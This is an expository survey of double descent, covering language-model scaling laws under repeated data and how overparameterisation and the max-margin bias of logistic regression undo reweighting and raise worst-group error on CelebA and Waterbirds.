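The steady improvement of language models with size can look like a second descent. Researchers usually describe it with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. The best known is the Chinchilla law:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and L the loss on held-out text. E is the loss that remains because language is unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by too small a model and too little text. They only shrink as N and D grow, so the formula has no peak. It also assumes that every token is new, so the models it describes have not reached an interpolation threshold.

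Jeffares and van der Schaar extend their argument about regularisation and early stopping to scaling studies of language models, where double descent generally does not appear. For models that train on each token once, a simpler explanation is that they do not interpolate their training data. Scaling laws also describe only average loss, not worst-group accuracy, which researchers have studied in vision-language models.

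### Wider models on a small, fixed text

A language model can reach the interpolation threshold when it trains repeatedly on a small text. Few published experiments vary the model's width under these conditions and continue far enough to show a second descent.

Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, trained 12-layer transformers for up to 50 epochs on about 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare. They compared ordinary language models with discrete diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words. After about 21 epochs, the ordinary models' test loss began to show a peak at an embedding dimension (width) of around 400. The diffusion models' test loss peaked at around 600, and only after 33 epochs. For both, the loss stayed high at larger widths, with no pronounced second descent. There was no peak with early stopping.

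The peak occurs far from the point where the number of parameters equals the number of training tokens. At a width of 400, the table of word vectors alone has 20 million entries, or 66 per training token. Fraij and Dauncey suggest that the second descent of image classifiers may not carry over to language generation. One tiny dataset is not enough to establish that, and the 2019 transformers did have a peak as width increased on translation data.

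Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, used 200 million tokens of web text and models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned the number of epochs for each size. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, the largest model still did worse than one with 600 million parameters. When they also tuned weight decay, the loss fell steadily with size, following

$$L=3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

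with N in billions. The two largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. The authors connect this to the regression result that the best penalty removes the peak. Their experiments leave open whether the loss at the usual weight decay would eventually fall again in models larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

Averaging the predictions of several models helped even more. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the formula's limit for a single model of any size. Repetition also worked for mathematical text, where an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed standard training on the full 73 billion.

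### The cost of repeating text

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla law. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of extra passes through them, the simplest version is

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^{\beta}}+P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The formula fitted the tested models, which had up to a billion parameters and trained for up to 16 epochs, much better than earlier laws did. For a fixed text and number of epochs, the loss it predicts falls and then rises as model size N grows. The predicted loss cannot fall a second time, so the formula describes only the range of sizes tested.

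A larger model can still be the better choice if it is trained for fewer epochs. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing, the best choice under the Chinchilla law was 700 million parameters and ten epochs, while under a more detailed version of the new formula it was 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both. The larger model had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7, against 20.4 for the smaller one, although it had more than four parameters per token. Strong weight decay reduced the penalty coefficient P by about 70%.

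Two later papers suggest other ways to limit overfitting on repeated text. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found that running the same layers several times improved a model more efficiently than adding parameters, and hardly changed the best weight decay. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that smaller batches can lower the validation loss.

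Repeating only part of the training text produces a different kind of peak, with held-out loss highest at an intermediate number of repeats. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters. They kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied how many times each document appeared. At the peak, loss was typically about 3% higher than without repetition. For the largest model, the worst case was about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens, which wasted the equivalent of a third of the computing.

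The paper reports the same peak in a linear regression that omits some relevant features and contains duplicate examples. When a few examples have very many copies, the model can memorise them with little effect on the rest of the fit. When many examples have only a few copies each, they behave almost like ordinary data. Between these extremes, the model distorts its fit to match many examples that count too heavily. The language model's peak does not mark the point where the model runs out of storage, since 4.5 million tokens is about one for every 76 parameters, far below the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured.

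Morris and colleagues found a peak at the capacity limit by varying the amount of data rather than the width of the model. On both random strings and web text, test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity. It fell quickly once additional data exceeded that capacity and took the model out of the interpolating regime. They argue that a model without room to store each example separately has to rely on patterns that the examples share.

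## Wider models on CelebA and Waterbirds, with error measured by group

In 2020 Sagawa and colleagues trained models of increasing width on CelebA and Waterbirds and measured both average and worst-group test error. Past the interpolation threshold, average error fell while worst-group error rose substantially.

In 2019, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found that reweighting and group DRO lowered worst-group error in strongly regularised networks but failed in standard networks that could reach zero training error. Extra parameters, like weaker regularisation, let a network fit more of its training data, which led to the suspicion that size alone could cause the same failure. The 2020 experiments tested this.

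### The networks and the random features

On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet10, a ten-layer version of the ResNet18, at widths from 1 to 96. They trained for 50 epochs at a fixed learning rate, without data augmentation, and averaged the errors over the last ten epochs.

On Waterbirds they trained only a linear classifier. A fixed ResNet-18, which had already learned from other photographs, turned each image into a list of 512 numbers, x. From this list they computed m random features,

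$$\varphi(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$$

where each of the m rows of W is a random direction and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They then fitted an unregularised logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to these features. The size of the model is m, which they varied from 1 to 10,000. As in the random-features experiments of Belkin and colleagues, a larger model has more features to combine but never learns new ones.

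Both experiments used reweighting, which on CelebA gives a photograph of a blond man about 52 times the weight of a photograph of a non-blond woman. Sagawa and colleagues chose reweighting over group DRO because it is simpler, although they consider group DRO typically more effective.

### Error in the worst group

Large models had lower average test error than small ones on both datasets, consistent with earlier double descent research. On each dataset, the model with the lowest worst-group error was too small to fit its training data.

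| Dataset | Best model for the worst group | Its worst-group training error | Its worst-group test error | Worst-group test error at zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet10 of width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

On CelebA, the interpolating networks did worse than random guessing on the worst group. The smallest network tested had the lowest worst-group error, so there was no first descent in the results.

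These gaps are much too large to be due to chance. On CelebA the gap is more than 34 points, against a standard error of at most 3.7 for blond men. On Waterbirds it is at least 15.8 points, against a standard error of about 2 for waterbirds on land. Picking the best of many model sizes by test error makes the small models' error look slightly lower than it is, but the effect is far too small to explain the gaps.

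The interpolating models had the highest test error on the smallest groups, which were blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, even though they classified every training example in these groups correctly. Sagawa and colleagues informally call this memorising, meaning that a model fits the examples through patterns that do not carry over to new ones.

Such failures barely raise the average error. In slides for a talk on the paper, Sagawa and colleagues give the errors of a standard Waterbirds model from their earlier work.

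| Group | Share of training set | Error | Contribution to average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 0.4% | 0.3 points |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 5% | 1.1 points |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 21% | 0.8 points |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 40% | 0.5 points |

The groups' contributions add up to an average error of about 2.7%, rounded to 3% in the slides. Correcting every mistake on waterbirds on land would lower this average by only half a percentage point.

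### The interpolation threshold and the shape of the curve

The 90-feature model is far below the interpolation threshold on Waterbirds, although later estimates of the threshold differ. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) used the same random-features setup and put the threshold at 400 features. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) put it at 1,000. In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021), a linear classifier could separate the training data perfectly at 500 features, the smallest size tested.

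The threshold therefore depends partly on the training procedure, as does the effective model complexity of Nakkiran and colleagues. A perfect linear classifier may exist at 500 features even if a given training run doesn't find it. All of these estimates are well below 4,795 features, or one parameter per training image, because a classifier only has to put each image on the correct side of a boundary, and the ResNet-18's features already make that fairly easy.

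Past the threshold, worst-group error stayed high. On CelebA it was above 60% for the networks with zero training error, and in a simulation described below it levelled off at about 55%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error among the interpolating models was 42.4%. The error may have peaked near the threshold and then partly fallen. Even so, it remained at least 15.8 points above that of the best small model, so a second descent would not be a reason to prefer a large one.

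### Training without reweighting

Sagawa and colleagues also trained the models with ERM. The best average test error was 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds. Worst-group error was over 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, and it was high whether or not the models were large enough to interpolate.

This control shows that small models do well on the worst group only because of reweighting, and that making the model larger removes the benefit. On Waterbirds, the best interpolating model with reweighting had nearly the same worst-group error as models trained without it. With ERM, worst-group error would be high at any model size, so a larger model would do much less harm.

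Veldanda and colleagues measured the same thing in more detail on CelebA. They trained an 18-layer ResNet without reweighting at widths from 1 to 64, repeated each run ten times, and placed the interpolation threshold at width 11. They measured unfairness as the gap between the shares of blond men and blond women that the network fails to identify as blond.

| Width | Average test error | Gap between blond men and blond women |
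|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.74% | 48.8 points |
| 7 | 5.07% | 47.4 points |
| 9 | 5.31% | 44.8 points |
| 13 | 5.52% | 42.8 points |
| 19 | 5.36% | 44.0 points |
| 55 | 4.98% | 44.1 points |
| 64 | 4.99% | 42.5 points |

Average error rises to a peak just past the threshold and then falls, though not to its level at width 5. The gap has no such peak. It narrows by about six points as the network approaches the threshold and then stays between 42 and 45 points, a variation within the uncertainty of roughly two points on each value. The early narrowing may not be an improvement, because the gap also shrinks when a network misclassifies more blond women, and average error was rising over the same widths.

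The gap also gives a lower bound on the error for blond men, because that error equals the gap plus the error for blond women. A network with a gap of 42.5 points, for example, misses at least 42.5% of blond men. Every network in the table misses at least two in five blond men, which agrees with the ERM control.

Later work on ERM is more favourable to larger models. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the size of many vision and language networks and found that larger models either improved worst-group performance or did not harm it. Theoretical results depend on the setting. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) proves that increasing model size always helps the minority in a random-features regression where the two groups follow different rules. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues,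 2024) finds gaps between groups that adding parameters did not close.

### How far the image experiments reach

The main curves come from two datasets and one training objective, and the ResNet10 is small. On Waterbirds, the image features are frozen. If they were trained, the network might learn to separate the bird from its background or rely on the background even more, and we can't tell which from these results.

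The curves also don't show the effect of early stopping or regularisation, both common in practice. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation improved the worst-group error of large models but made their average error worse. Their experiments are good evidence that a larger model can undo the effect of reweighting when training continues to zero error, but weaker evidence about large networks trained in the usual way. Two datasets also cannot establish how common the problem is.

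The photographs also cannot show which features the models used, because the groups in CelebA and Waterbirds may differ in many ways besides the spurious feature, such as the number of wrong labels. Sagawa and colleagues therefore built artificial data in which the groups differ in only one respect.

### A simulation in which the spurious feature is known

Each point in the simulation has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either 1 or −1. The input is a list of 200 numbers, of which 100 are core features and 100 are spurious features:

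$$x_{\text{core}}\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mathbf 1,\ \sigma^2_{\text{core}}I),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\mid a\sim\mathcal N(a\mathbf 1,\ \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}I)$$

Each core feature is the label plus random noise, and each spurious feature is the attribute plus random noise. In the main setting, the noise variance is 100 for the core features and 1 for the spurious ones. The training set has 3,000 points. The attribute equals the label in 2,700 of them, which form two majority groups of 1,350 each, and is the opposite of the label in the other 300, which form two minority groups of 150 each.

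These settings make the spurious features an easy shortcut for a classifier. A single core feature is a weak predictor of the label because its noise has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging all 100 core features reduces this to 1, and a classifier that uses the sign of the average is wrong 15.9% of the time in every group. The noise in the average of the spurious features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so that average identifies the attribute almost without error. The table shows the errors that ideal classifiers would make with unlimited training data, calculated from the simulation's settings.

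| Classifier | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core features only | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Spurious features only | 0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Best combination for average error | 1.8% | 53.9% | 7.0% |

The classifier with the lowest possible average error is wrong on more than half of the minority. Because ERM minimises average error, limited data and a badly chosen model size do not fully explain its poor results on small groups. When reweighting makes all four groups count equally, the attribute carries no information about the label, and the best classifier uses only the core features.

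Sagawa and colleagues then trained reweighted logistic regressions on random features, as they had on Waterbirds, and varied the number of features. The lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, came from an underparameterised model. As the model grew far past the threshold, worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, while average error was lower than in the small models. With ERM, worst-group error was over 48%.

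The plateau is close to 53.9%, the figure for the classifier with the lowest possible average error. This may be partly a coincidence, since models trained on 3,000 points are far from ideal. But it fits the idea that large reweighted models end up behaving much like models trained without reweighting.

The errors of individual groups also support this. A model with 80 random features had low training and test error in all four groups, so it must have relied mainly on the core features. A model with 10,000 had zero training error in every group and very low test error on majority points, but high test error on minority points. In this simulation, minority and majority points differ only in whether the attribute matches the label, so the large model must have used the spurious features.

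To check this, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with noise centred on zero. An overparameterised model then had the lowest worst-group error, as the ordinary double descent results would predict. Without a spurious signal, nothing in the input distinguishes majority points from minority points with the same label, so the worst group's error is close to the average error and falls with it.

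### Changing the majority share and the clarity of the spurious feature

Sagawa and colleagues next set the share of points in the majority groups to 50%, 70%, 90% and 99%. The larger the share, the more extra model size harmed the worst group. With a 50% share, overparameterised models had lower worst-group error than every underparameterised model.

The groups are also effectively alike in the balanced case. All four have the same number of points and the same noise, so they have the same expected error. And because the attribute doesn't predict the label, the model has no shortcut to learn.

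The classifier that minimises average error has a minority error of 16% at a majority share of 50%, 28% at 70%, 54% at 90% and 90% at 99%. These are calculated values for training without reweighting, but they show how strongly the incentive to use the spurious feature grows with the majority share.

Small reweighted models also got worse as the majority share rose. The total stayed at 3,000 points, so raising the majority share from 50% to 99% also cut the minority from 1,500 points to 30. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having few minority examples. Subsampling, which balances the groups by discarding majority examples, is relevant to that question.

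Sagawa and colleagues also varied how clear the spurious features are compared with the core features, using the ratio

$$r=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}$$

A higher ratio means less noisy spurious features. They kept the core noise at 100 and changed only the spurious noise, so the lowest possible worst-group error for a classifier that uses only core features stayed at 15.9%. The third column is calculated from these settings.

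| Ratio r | Spurious noise variance | How often the spurious features alone misread the attribute | Effect of a much larger model on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | almost never | harmful |
| 1 | 100 | 16% | harmful |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 38% | helpful |

With 90% of points in the majority, increasing model size raised worst-group error even when the core and spurious features were equally noisy. It lowered worst-group error only when the spurious features were noisier than the core ones. The relative noise of the features made little difference to small models, which did not rely much on the spurious features. Average error fell with size in all of these settings.

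The simulation cannot predict results on a new dataset, because nobody knows the ratio for real photographs. A hospital could count how often a scanner type and a diagnosis occur together, but would find it much harder to measure how clearly a network detects each one. Sagawa and colleagues add that real labels may depend on the input in a more complicated way than spurious attributes do, and that training may favour the simpler rule.

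The large models fail even though they have enough capacity to avoid it. They could use the patterns the small models found, which work for every group, and memorise the few training points those patterns get wrong. This would give zero training error and a low worst-group error. Training instead produced models that use the spurious feature and memorise the minority points. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards memorising as few points as possible, and they proved a version of the result for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features.

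## Why a linear classifier that fits every example can rely on a spurious feature

In the simulation described above, large reweighted models used the spurious features and memorised the minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues explain this with a simpler linear model, in which the only effect of extra parameters is to make memorising possible. Many classifiers fit the training data, so the explanation depends on which one logistic regression finds and why example weights don't affect the result.

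### A model with separate features for memorising

As in the simulation, each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, which match in the majority groups and differ in the minority groups. It now has N + 2 features:

$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2_{\text{core}}),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}),\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N}I_N\right)$$

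The core and spurious features are now single numbers, and the N noise features contain no information about the label or the attribute. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w is its list of weights.

The noise features let the classifier memorise individual examples. Each example's noise vector has a squared length of about σ²_noise, whatever the number of noise features N. The inner product of two examples' noise vectors is typically only about σ²_noise/√N, so with a million noise features the vectors are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to w therefore changes that example's score and hardly affects the score of any other example, including new ones.

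This model simplifies the earlier simulation by replacing the 100 core features with their average, which has variance 1, and the 100 spurious features with their average, which has variance 0.01. Sagawa and colleagues found that the two set-ups behave alike when the models are large. Very small random-features models do worse than small linear ones because a few random features represent the input poorly.

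### Logistic regression tends to the max-margin classifier

The margin of an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. A dataset is linearly separable if some w gives every example a positive margin. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out that separability is almost certain when there are many more features than examples, because the minimum-norm solution then fits every label exactly.

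In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out which direction the weight vector w settles on when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on such data. Predictions depend only on this direction. The length of w grows without limit, because doubling a separating w doubles every margin and lowers the loss further, so no finite w minimises the loss.

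Once the margins are large, each gradient step adds approximately the sum of e^(−margin)·yx over the examples. Suppose w is K times a fixed vector that gives two examples margins of 1 and 2. Their contributions are then proportional to e^(−K) and e^(−2K), and at K = 10 the first is about 22,000 times the second. In the long run, only the examples with the smallest margin, called support vectors, affect the direction of w. This makes w a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that characterises the max-margin classifier:

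$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i$$

Maximising the smallest margin for a fixed length of w is equivalent to finding the shortest w whose margins are all at least 1. Zhao notes that this solution has the same role in separable classification as the minimum-norm solution does in regression.

Soudry and colleagues prove that the weights after t steps equal ŵ log t plus a remainder, which stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance between the direction of the weights and the max-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t.

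### Why fixed weights do not change the limit

Multiplying an example's loss by a weight c is the same as subtracting log c from its margin, because

$$c\,e^{-\text{margin}}=e^{-(\text{margin}-\log c)}$$

In the CelebA experiments, reweighting gave a photograph of a blond man about 52 times the weight of one of a non-blond woman. That weight offsets a difference in margin of only log 52, or about 4, which becomes negligible as the margins grow into the hundreds.

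Suppose a majority example is at x = −1 with label −1, a minority example is at x = 1 with label 1, and the minority example's loss is multiplied by 9. The classifier predicts the sign of wx + b. With the loss e^(−margin), the best b for any slope w is ½ log 9, or about 1.1, so the boundary between the classes is at −1.1/w. At w = 2 the boundary is at −0.55, closer to the majority example. At w = 10 it is at −0.11, and at w = 100 it is almost exactly halfway between the examples, where it would be without weights. But gradient descent with step size 1 takes about 3,700 steps to reach w = 10 and more than 10⁴² to reach w = 100.

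Sagawa and colleagues define their reweighted classifier slightly differently, as the limit of logistic regression as the ridge penalty shrinks to zero, but this is also the max-margin classifier. Reweighting and ERM therefore have the same limit on separable data. They also have the same limit in overparameterised regression with a squared loss, because a weighted gradient step still adds a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit that is such a sum.

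### Reweighting fades in deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights also lose their effect in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. By the end, that share had no clear relation to the weights.

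On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in random seed. The 82% may be slightly inflated because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote of nine networks.

The effect of reweighting also faded in BERT, a language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Reweighting can therefore still matter in training runs of ordinary length.

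Flipping 5% of the image labels made little difference, since the network could still separate its training set. A ridge penalty preserved some of the class weights' effect, probably because it stops the network's parameters from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does not limit the parameters' size and did not preserve the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, preserved some of it in a ResNet, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. Removing examples of one class did change the predictions. Byrd and Lipton weighted classes rather than groups, and their experiments involved no spurious feature.

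Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that on separable data, any example weights between 1/M and M leave the max-margin limit of gradient descent unchanged. The weights affect only how quickly gradient descent approaches that limit, and concentrating them on the eventual support vectors speeds it up. On data that are not separable, the weights influence the final classifier.

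They also extended the result to neural networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. As the penalty on the network's weights approaches zero, the smallest margin, relative to the size of those weights, approaches its maximum however the training examples are weighted. This does not show that different example weights produce the same network, because two nonlinear networks with equal smallest margins may classify new inputs differently.

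Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied methods that keep changing the weights on the examples during training. In overparameterised models, these methods also end up close to ERM, and adding a penalty does not help if it is too small to affect training accuracy much.

Reweighting helps early in training for a separate reason. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four classes of digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. With ERM, the network learned to tell the two large classes apart by step 40, but did not separate the two small ones until step 183. With reweighting, it made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70.

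In the theoretical model, the time a network takes to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to a singular value of the label matrix. If each large class has R times as many examples as each small class, the singular value for telling the large classes apart is about √R times the one for telling the small classes apart. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency makes the learning times nearly equal, but training still ends at the same fit. The model replaces each training image's features with freely adjustable numbers, so it describes how quickly a network fits its training set but not how well it classifies new images.

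### The cost of memorising

The max-margin classifier is the shortest w that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so what matters is how much length each way of fitting the data requires. Suppose that the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular and all have squared length σ²_noise. Raising one example's margin by d then requires adding d/σ²_noise times its noise vector, which adds d²/σ²_noise to the squared length of w. After the cheapest possible memorising, the total is

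$$\|w\|^2=w_{\text{core}}^2+w_{\text{spu}}^2+\frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\big(0,\ 1-y_i(w_{\text{core}}x_{\text{core},i}+w_{\text{spu}}x_{\text{spu},i})\big)^2$$

In effect, the max-margin classifier fits the core and spurious features by minimising a loss with a ridge penalty. Every example counts equally in this loss, whatever weight it had in training, which is why a large reweighted model behaves much like one trained with ERM.

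Sagawa and colleagues compare two extreme ways of fitting the data. Their Proposition 1 states that some classifier fits every example without using the core feature and has

$$\|w\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where n_min is the number of minority examples. In the proof, w_spu is about 1.3. This gives every majority example a margin of at least 1, because the spurious feature is always within 0.2 of the attribute. A minority example can have a margin as low as −1.6, so the classifier has to memorise it by raising its margin by about 2.6.

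Proposition 2 states that every classifier that fits all the examples without using the spurious feature has

$$\|w\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The constants γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ do not depend on the number of examples, n. The core feature is noisy in every group, so a classifier that relies on it has to memorise a constant fraction of all n examples. When the minority is a small enough part of the data, using the spurious feature instead gives a weight vector w with a smaller norm.

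A training set has 3,000 examples, a core feature with noise variance 1 and an almost noiseless spurious feature. The core feature has the wrong sign for 15.9% of the examples, so a classifier that relies on it must memorise about 476. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature must memorise the whole minority, which is 300 examples at a 10% share and 1,500 at 50%. The two counts are equal at a minority share of about 16%, so by this heuristic the preferred solution changes near that share.

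The count is crude because some examples need more memorising than others and a classifier can combine the two features. Minimising the formula for ‖w‖² accounts for both. The last column of the table gives the resulting error on the minority, assuming a noiseless spurious feature and far more noise features than examples.

| Minority share | Memorised with the spurious feature | Memorised with the core feature | Minority error of the max-margin classifier |
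|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 476 | 58% |
| 16% | 480 | 476 | 45% |
| 30% | 900 | 476 | 28% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 476 | 16% |

The classifier's reliance on the spurious feature changes gradually. At a 10% share, the calculated error of 58% is close to the plateau of about 55% in the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues.

### Theorem 1

Sagawa and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about all classifiers that fit the data, including those that combine the features. Write n_maj for the number of majority examples. The conditions are:

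- at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority, and n_min is at least 100;
- σ²_core is at least 1;
- σ²_spu is at most 1/(16 log(100 n_maj));
- σ²_noise is at most n_maj/600².

If the number of noise features, N, is large enough, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. Without noise features, reweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below 1/4 as the number of examples grows without limit, provided that the minority share is exactly one in 2,001, the core variance is 1 and the spurious feature is noiseless.

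The proof starts from the classifier in Proposition 1. The max-margin classifier's weight vector can have no larger a norm than this one's, and memorising examples increases the norm, so the max-margin classifier can memorise at most one in 200 majority examples. If it relied mainly on the core feature, it would have to memorise many more. It must therefore give the spurious feature a large weight, which makes it wrong on most unseen minority examples.

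The conditions are much stricter than the effect seems to require. They imply at least 200,000 majority examples and a spurious variance below 0.004. The extreme imbalance comes from loose constants, because the proof allows up to 6.8 units of squared length for memorising a minority example and counts only 0.81 for a majority one. The proof also requires the noise vectors to be so close to perpendicular that N, the number of features, must be on the order of n¹², which is more than 10⁶³. In the simulations, a much smaller imbalance and far fewer features were enough to cause harm.

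### Every separating rule can fail

Theorem 1 concerns the max-margin classifier, so a training method that converges to a different classifier might avoid relying on the spurious feature. Wald, Yona, Shalit and Carmon show in *Malign Overfitting* that in some settings no method that separates the training data can avoid this.

Their training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals. In an environment with parameter θ, the inputs follow

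$$x\mid y\sim\mathcal N\big(y\mu_c+y\theta\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I_d\big)$$

The core direction is μ_c, μ_s is a spurious direction perpendicular to it, and d is the number of features. The link between the spurious direction and the label has strength θ, which can be anything from −1 to 1 and changes between environments. A linear classifier is invariant if its weights are perpendicular to μ_s, so that a change in θ does not affect its predictions. A classifier's robust error is its highest error for any θ.

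The theorem covers classifiers that separate the training data with a normalised margin of at least γ. The normalised margin is the smallest margin divided by the length of w and by σ√d, which is roughly the length of an input. Without this requirement, one could make any classifier fit every training example by adding a special case for each.

Suppose that each environment has more than 65 examples, and that θ is 1 in the first environment and not too far below zero in the second. For any γ up to 1/(4√n), where n is the total number of examples, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension d for which the following three results all hold with a probability of at least 99%. Averaging the inputs, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier that separates the data. Every learning rule that separates the data with margin γ has a robust error of at least 1/2. Another algorithm,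 which does not separate the data, has a robust error as close to zero as desired.

A learned classifier w must be close to a weighted sum of the training examples. When d is very large and μ_c and μ_s point in random directions, any other component of w has almost no overlap with μ_c or μ_s. The training inputs are also nearly perpendicular to each other, so an example's margin depends mainly on its own coefficient in the sum. Every coefficient must therefore be positive for the classifier to separate the data.

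For example, suppose 800 examples come from an environment with θ = 1 and 100 from one with θ = 0, and the spurious signal μ_s is twice as long as the core signal μ_c. With equal coefficients, the ratio of spurious to core signal in the classifier's score is 4 × 800/900, or about 3.6. In a new environment with parameter θ, the average score is proportional to 1 + 3.6θ. This is negative at θ = −1, so the classifier is wrong more often than not. For the classifier to be invariant, the coefficients of the first 800 examples would have to add up to zero, so some of them could not be positive.

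In this setting, the classifier μ_c is invariant and separates the data with high probability. But no algorithm can reliably pick out such a classifier from the training data, because many other separating classifiers look just as good on that data.

The algorithm that succeeds uses half of the data from each environment to calculate an average classifier for that environment. It then uses the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers, requiring examples with label 1 to have the same average score in both environments. Because the environments differ only in θ, this constraint forces the combination to be nearly perpendicular to μ_s. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it cannot satisfy the constraint by memorising.

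In simulations, five existing methods for reducing reliance on spurious features, including group DRO, did better than ERM when d was small. Their advantage shrank as they began to interpolate, but the two-stage algorithm kept its robust accuracy.

On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues trained linear classifiers on random features, with a penalty for missing waterbirds more often on one background than on the other. The penalty reduced this gap in small models but had no effect from about 1,000 features upwards, where the models interpolated. A version of the two-stage algorithm reduced the gap by about 20% at every model size. This improvement is modest, and it was measured on the gap rather than on worst-group error.

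### How much depends on the assumptions

The guarantee in *Malign Overfitting* does not require imbalanced data if the spurious feature is uninformative in the second environment and the core signal is weak enough. If the second environment instead reverses the correlation completely, as the minority groups in Waterbirds do, the guarantee applies only when at most about one example in 4,600 comes from that environment, which is an even stricter condition than in Theorem 1. Both theorems prove that harmful cases exist, but they don't show how common such cases are among real datasets.

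Training to the limit is a strong assumption too, since the direction of w converges so slowly. The optimiser also matters, because Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, unlike gradient descent, is not biased towards the max-margin classifier. Strong regularisation also keeps training away from this limit. It lowered the worst-group error of Sagawa and colleagues' large reweighted models, and the best of those models did not reach zero training error.

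If the data are not separable, weights have a lasting effect but need adjusting. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this case for a linear classifier with d features and n examples, where δ = d/n is between 0 and 1. For two classes with normally distributed features and a squared loss, they found the minority weight that makes the two error rates equal:

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

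where π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the minority and majority classes. With a 20% minority and one feature for every five examples, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7. If δ is larger than twice the minority share, no weight can make the error rates equal. The effect of reweighting therefore weakens well before the model can fit every example. Tests on CelebA hair texture, where the best weight was larger when there were fewer training examples, agreed with this.

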